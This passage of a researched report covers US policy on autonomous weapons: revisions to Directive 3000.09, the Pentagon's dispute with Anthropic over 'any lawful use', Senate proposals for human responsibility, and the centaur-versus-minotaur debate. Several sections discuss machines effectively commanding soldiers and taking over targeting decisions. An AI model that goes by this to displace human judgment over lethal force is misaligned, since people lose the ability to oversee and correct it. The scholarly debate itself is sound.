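The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, citing advances in technology, changes in its own organisation, and a requirement to renew directives periodically. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. The new version added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, the flow chart, and a working group to advise on which weapons need a review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible and whose experiments on automation bias came out the same year, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and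 that it prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

His description is mostly fair, but some of the smaller changes gave the military more freedom. The revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which suited a force about to buy many more of them, and dropped the explicit rule for weapons that lose their communications link. The clearer procedure may have had a larger effect than either change, because a programme manager who can see what the reviewers want is more likely to propose an autonomous weapon than one who assumes the Pentagon forbids them.

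There is no public count of the weapons that officials have reviewed, approved or refused. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has required an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons through 2029, but it goes to the defence committees, so some legislators may know figures that the public does not.

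A published count would still be hard to interpret. It would leave out exempt systems such as the automatic mode of Aegis, and it might count several variants of a weapon as one approval. A list with no refusals could mean that officials approve everything, but it could equally mean that a demanding review leads the services to drop weak proposals beforehand, as intended.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

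On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy that would require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models in place of the limits they had set. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the order implied the department would also reassess its own restraints.

Requiring only that use be "lawful" restricts autonomous weapons little, because no American law or treaty bans them as such. The directive's limits are departmental policy, which the department can rewrite. A vendor that accepts any lawful use therefore relies on the Pentagon to keep any rules that go beyond the law of war.

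Anthropic, whose Claude model was already part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the model in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do either, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

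On weapons, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what was safe than about who should decide. The Pentagon's directive already required testing and senior approval. Anthropic's safeguard was stricter in one respect, since no deputy secretary could waive it. The Pentagon's objection to that has some force, because an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers for its wars. But Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses better than most officials who would have reviewed a weapon built on it, and a company has good reason not to sell its product for a task it thinks the product will fail at.

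In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. It declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep a company's products out of defence work. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case went on. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. By then the Pentagon was moving to replace Claude in Maven, so a win in court might not restore Anthropic's safeguards there.

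### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its Directive 3000.09. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the update was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use.

A week later, Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing, or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

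Ending the senior review would mainly speed up weapons that choose their own targets, such as the loitering weapon above. It would not affect a wingman that waits for the pilot's order, because that wingman doesn't need the review. Shorter testing would affect both. The military's complaint about testing is reasonable, because drones and jammers in Ukraine change within weeks, and a weapon that spends a year in trials may be obsolete when it arrives. A revision could let engineers make small software changes quickly and require full trials only for new targets or surroundings, which would remove this barrier without reducing the human role.

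Later in June, news outlets reported a change to targeting doctrine, which tells staffs how to choose and approve targets. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from the Russian tabloid Life.ru, credits the story to Bloomberg, whose reporters had seen internal documents. A fuller summary from Sputnik, which is Russian state media, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), says that people initiate actions under the present rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might even require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs told reporters that the revision followed years of study.

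These are second-hand accounts from outlets with an interest in making American plans sound alarming, so the exact wording is uncertain. If they are broadly right, the important change is that a machine could start the process. An officer who asks a machine for targets has decided that an attack may be needed, while one who receives a proposal the machine began by itself can only let it continue or stop it, a role known as being "on the loop". However, the reported doctrine describes this as a possible future, and in current practice a person still starts the process.

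The new directive was due by 3 September, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's latest plans for autonomy without mentioning one. The rewrite may be late, or the department may have finished it without releasing it. A law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it, but not to tell the public. Until a new version is published, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 version.

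The Pentagon is already reorganising, before the rewrite is finished. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange". The quoted mission doesn't mention human judgment, though one wouldn't expect safeguards in a mission statement.

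### Putting the standard into law

Congress has considered making the directive's main requirements law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The provision largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

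According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and the military must keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned using AI to choose nuclear targets.

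"Responsibility" is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for a loitering weapon that nobody can recall. The requirements for supervision and intervention are potentially much stricter, because nobody can supervise a weapon or intervene once jamming has cut it off. Read literally, they could rule out loitering weapons in the conditions for which the military wants them. The committee probably did not intend that, since in the same draft it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A final law would have to settle whether a chance to intervene before the link fails is enough.

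The autonomy provisions are still a proposal, and the bill's progress has depended mostly on disputes over other matters. Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version over the war with Iran, when a vote to proceed failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own bill by 216 to 212 eight days later. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that House leaders also planned to attach a contested measure on voter identification. By 18 September the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text, and POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, expected that the Senate might rely on its committee's draft. The bill's contents were apparently still unsettled on 12 November, when Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported on efforts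 to remove an unrelated section.

The best argument for a law is that it would last. One deputy secretary issued the directive, another rewrote it, and a president has now ordered a third version within 90 days, all without a vote. Current law guarantees only that Congress will hear about a change afterwards.

Opponents of a statute can answer that it would be hard to correct. The Pentagon kept the directive's term "appropriate" flexible because no single level of human involvement suits both a missile defence system and a loitering weapon, and a definition fixed in 2026 may fit the weapons of 2030 badly. Officials have also warned for years that the United States might have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals did. They add, as the government argued in a March 2018 paper, that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and less harmful to civilians. Requiring a person to approve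 every shot would give up that benefit wherever it proved real.

This objection is weaker against the Senate's draft, which keeps the word "appropriate" and doesn't require approval for each shot. Critics of autonomous weapons have more reason to be disappointed, because a law this flexible could make such weapons seem like settled policy while leaving the human role almost as vague as before. The draft's practical requirements would probably do more than its language about responsibility. Records of how a weapon chose its target would help investigators tell a machine's error from a commander's, and a database of near misses could reveal a fault before it killed anyone. Both depend on people to run tests and study the results, and the draft gives much of that work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds.

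## Did teaming limit military autonomy or prepare the way for it?

Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, so any stricter limit had to come from elsewhere, possibly from Work's promise that people would make every offensive decision to kill. Teaming may have restrained the Pentagon by shaping what it designed, bought and expected. It may have reassured people without ruling anything out. Or it may have accurately described a period when machines needed people, one that will end as machines improve.

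### A restraint, a reassurance or a stage

Work presented teaming as a restraint. The best evidence for that would be a programme that the Pentagon redesigned, delayed or refused because it would have removed the human from the team. Sparrow and Henschke call the centaur idea highly influential, citing the prominence of human-machine teaming in Pentagon, Army and Navy plans. But the Army plan dates from 2010, so some of the interest in teaming predates Work's speech.

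The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is the most plausible example of a design shaped by teaming. The Air Force paired these drones with crewed fighters, but without an interest in teaming it might have bought drones that fought alone. The pairing does not determine whether the pilot or the drone chooses the target, however.

Neither Sparrow and Henschke's article nor Sparrow's later discussion with Scharre names a weapon that the Pentagon changed or rejected to keep a person in charge, though there could be one the public has not heard of. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review. Without a named case, the view that teaming limited autonomy rests on what officials promised.

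Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, comes closest to calling teaming a reassurance. He and Scharre discussed the idea in June 2023 on *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, an Army War College podcast. Sparrow said the centaur was "kind of reassuring" to people in the military because, in that model, they would stay in charge and robots would do the grunt work. He compared this to a sales pitch, since nobody sells AI to professionals by telling them it does their job better than they do. He did not accuse the Pentagon of trying to deceive anyone.

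Sparrow names no weapon that Congress or the public accepted only because of the reassurance, which would be needed to show that it mattered. The directive had offered a route to approval since 2012, so the Pentagon did not need the centaur to keep autonomous weapons available. Talk of partnership did not always work either, since Google's employees still protested against Project Maven. Stronger support comes from Defense Secretary Hegseth, who answered "It has to be both" when asked whether to equip troops with AI or replace them with autonomous systems, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*.

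The view that teaming will last only until machines can work without people goes back to Licklider. Kendall suspected the same in 2016, and Scharre now accepts it for chess. If they are right, the centaur idea changed few decisions, because engineers would have kept people wherever machines could not yet do the work. But machines have replaced people one task at a time, not in a single period. Aegis had an automatic mode by 1986 and the Harpy was seeking out radars in the 1990s, long before Work's speech, while some newer systems still depend on a person.

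Some critics also deny that capable AI will inevitably make human involvement in war marginal. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, calls that expectation "techno-determinist".

The order of events could help decide between these readings. If the Pentagon stops requiring a person to approve targets only after realistic trials show that the machine chooses better alone, teaming was a stage on the way to autonomy. If it drops the requirement before anyone has run such trials, the promise of human control was mostly reassurance. If the trials favor the machine alone and the Pentagon still keeps the person, something is restraining it.

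### The minotaur

Sparrow and Henschke expect people and machines to keep working together, but with the roles reversed, so that the machine decides and people carry out the decision. They represent this team as a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

Their argument starts from the history of AI. Early researchers thought the hardest tasks to automate would be those that people find difficult, such as chess and mathematics. Seeing, walking and handling objects, which children do without thinking, turned out to be harder. Sparrow and Henschke write that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies," and they expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future.

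Some civilian employers already organise work this way. Amazon's warehouses use an algorithm to decide where to store goods so that collecting them takes less time, and workers could not find the goods without a handheld device to direct them. Software assigns truck drivers their loads and routes, and sensors track how they drive.

Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has obscured how hard physical tasks are for military machines, because an aircraft does not have to cross rubble or open a door. On land, people are still needed to move and load guns, build defences and clear buildings. At sea, they load weapons and service engines. Yet computers can already, or soon will, rank targets and control air defences. An artillery crew that loads a gun for software to aim and fire is an example of a minotaur, a team in which people do the physical work and a machine makes the decisions.

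Scharre argued that machines lack the judgment to choose targets in complicated situations. Sparrow and Henschke reply that some situations are simple. In a particular battle, every enemy tank or submarine may be a lawful target, and the machine then only has to distinguish these targets from civilian objects.

A machine could also end up in command without anyone giving it formal authority. Sparrow and Henschke imagine infantry wearing the Army's IVAS headset, for which the Army wanted software that would detect targets, predict tactics and help plan missions. Soldiers tend to trust a system that has usually been right. They may also have good reason to obey it, because it can combine information from sensors they cannot see, and a soldier who wrongly ignores a warning endangers the whole squad. Over time, they come to treat its advice as orders. If teams led by machines decide faster and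 win, other armies will copy them. Sparrow and Henschke even consider an AI general, though they say military simulations are not yet accurate enough for one.

The argument is most convincing for supply work and artillery. The infantry example has not worked out so far, since soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and the Army cancelled it. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice when they could check it, which suggests that deference is not automatic, although nobody's life depended on their answers. In the air, the machine already has a capable body, and a pilot who picks targets for a wingman that flies itself still forms a centaur team with it.

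Ukraine's drone crews show how a centaur could become a minotaur. Software could take over flying the drone, monitoring the sensor feeds and eventually deciding to strike, which is now the commander's job. The engineer's job of preparing the explosives would be the hardest to automate, so the last person on the team might be preparing weapons for a machine to use.

Sparrow and Henschke admit that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that which label fits depends on who is counted as part of the team. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but if the AI answers to a human officer, the larger unit may still be a centaur.

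### Scharre's reply

Scharre accepted most of the argument when he discussed it with Sparrow. He agreed that language models could do some of an office intern's work while robots still could not make a pot of coffee. He noted that when AI programs beat people at strategy games, both sides have the same pieces, so the machine's advantage lies in what a military would call command and control. He said that in chess the human "just gets in the way". He added that Kasparov now describes the person as a shepherd who picks the right program for a job instead of pairing with it.

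Scharre disagreed that performance should settle the question. He said that perhaps a machine should drive if it drives more safely than people, but that there may be other tasks machines should not do even if they can. He described decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. Societies can choose how they use a technology, as China and the United States have done with facial recognition.

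In 2016 Scharre argued that centaurs would fight better and that people should bear responsibility for killing. By 2023 he relied mainly on the second argument. Test results cannot refute it, but following it does not help a military in battle, and Sparrow doubted that militaries would keep to it when competing with one another. He said that if an adversary turned to AI command and started winning, it would be hard to refuse to do the same on the grounds that obeying machines is dehumanising. An army could not keep its human generals in reserve either, because they would lose their skills if they never fought.

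Both men gave reasons to expect slow change. Scharre pointed out that Mark Esper, as Secretary of Defense, had called AI his top priority, yet it received about 1 percent of the department's budget. Sparrow used to ask people who believed autonomous weapons would outperform humans whether they would build their next submarines with no space for a crew, and few would.

### Being advised and being commanded

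An adviser leaves a decision, and responsibility for it, with the person advised, while a commander makes the decision and can send that person to die. Sparrow and Henschke consider two objections to giving a machine a commander's power. The first draws on Kant, who held that nobody should treat people merely as tools. A machine seems unable to show people the respect this requires. The second comes from republican political thought, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power looks arbitrary because the machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons.

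But human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and soldiers consent to that when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke therefore doubt that either objection clearly distinguishes machine command from human command. They still sense that putting people under machines treats the machines as more important. Yet a machine that prevented friendly fire and found threats sooner would save the lives of some soldiers it commanded. They think a full judgment would have to resolve the conflict between respecting persons and achieving good results.

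Responsibility may mark a clearer difference between human and machine commanders, since a human can explain an order and stand trial for it. Sparrow and Henschke expect that when a machine orders soldiers into battle and parents ask who sent their child, the law will hold responsible someone further up the chain of command, who might have known nothing about the order. In a later podcast with Lushenko and Sparrow, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Henschke raises the related question of whether machine command would be legitimate.

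In practice, whether software advises or commands depends on what happens to people who reject its recommendations. Suppose it recommends crossing a street and a squad leader decides to wait. If the leader only has to give a reason, the software is advising. But if leaders face an inquiry whenever someone is hurt after they override the software, and none when they follow a bad recommendation, the software is effectively in command. A military that wants to keep software in an advisory role would have to examine both kinds of mistake equally.

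Sparrow would never base a decision to start a war on a machine's choice. He and Henschke also warn that objecting to machine command has wider consequences, because if machines should not tell people what to do, it is hard to see why they should be allowed to kill people.

### Replicator and its successor

The Pentagon's spending has moved quickly towards uncrewed systems. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Bajak reports that officials insisted people would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster computing and machine-to-machine communication to reduce people to supervisors, especially when drones attacked in swarms.

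Replicator's results are harder to establish than its aim. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced it, and CSIS's account of the change gives no figure for deliveries. The new group began in late 2025 with $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, 240 times as much and nearly 5 percent of the $1.15 trillion defence bill that the House passed. Work had expected the 2017 budget to include only about a quarter as much for testing all five of his categories. Because the $54 billion was a request, it is better evidence of the department's priorities than of what troops will receive.

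A military can buy uncrewed systems and still leave decisions to humans, since a drone can have a pilot on the ground. CSIS recounts that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. The scale of that rescue is a strong reason to take people out of aircraft, but it has no bearing on whether a human or a machine should choose the target.

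Large drone purchases do make it harder to keep people involved. At three to six people per attack, a thousand simultaneous drone strikes would occupy 3,000 to 6,000 people. CSIS calls buying drones "the easy part" and thinks only software can solve the staffing problem. It expects people to move first to remote-control stations and eventually to a supervisory role. Software purchases may therefore be a better guide to the human role than the number of drones. The War Department's AI strategy lists both AI-powered swarms and battle management agents as priority projects. An agent that assigned drones to targets would take over more human decisions than another thousand remotely piloted drones would.

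### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress to expect a subordinate command for autonomous warfare, but on 30 September he announced a full combatant command led by a four-star officer. In *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, Peniston (2026) counts it as the military's twelfth. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to have "service-like authorities", which Hegseth said would include control over its own budget and purchases. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component of it.

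A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Hegseth chose the name because English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in expensive armour at Agincourt in 1415, much as he hopes cheap drones will defeat costly weapons. The command needs legislation, but according to Vincent, West and Strasiser told senior officials that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act. They planned to choose a commander by 7 January.

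Their plans give people many roles. Hegseth promised career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", and front-line troops are to have more say over purchases and work with engineers to adapt equipment quickly. As reported, however, the plans do not cover who will approve an attack. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the team will measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution that troops can use at scale. A design that takes longer to deliver because it lets an operator check the target would earn no credit under that measure.

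The directive's rules apply to the command's weapons too until the Pentagon replaces those rules, so the omission does not mean that the command will remove people from the decision. Testing is a more immediate concern. Turse (2026) reports in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. West and Strasiser insist that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." If the command sent weapons that choose their own targets into combat before realistic trials, people would lose their role before anyone knew whether the machines did better than they had. That would support the view that teaming was a reassurance.

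### Where people still release the weapon

Much of the centaur model survives in daily practice. People still approve the attack in a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike and in Maven's targeting. A person also approved the Ghost Bat's first missile launch, and Air Force officials have promised that people will approve attacks by the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

Full autonomy has also taken longer than predicted. In 2023, Bajak found that few scientists, industry experts or Pentagon officials disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. By July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the country had deployed an offensive one.

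Most of these examples are weak evidence of restraint, because the machines cannot yet do the whole job, and a person would supervise the first test of any new weapon for safety. But C-RAM, the gun that defends bases against rockets and mortars, can destroy a target without human supervision. Sparrow and Henschke note that doctrine still requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. This requirement is what one would expect if the military were accepting a limit on autonomy.

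C-RAM does not show that the centaur idea created that limit, because Sparrow and Henschke date the system to 2010, five years before Work's speech, and its rule addresses a danger that the Patriot shootdowns exposed in 2003. They also suspect that C-RAM is a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. Records of how often operators refuse to fire, and how often they are right to do so, would help settle the matter, but Scharre's description of the system does not include them.

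The Army could drop the operator's role at C-RAM without rebuilding the gun, because that role comes from doctrine. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. It accepts that autonomy is valuable when communications fail or commanders need to decide quickly, but argues that such a minimum is necessary to keep the military effective. Such a law would protect the operator's role even if commanders came to see it as a delay.
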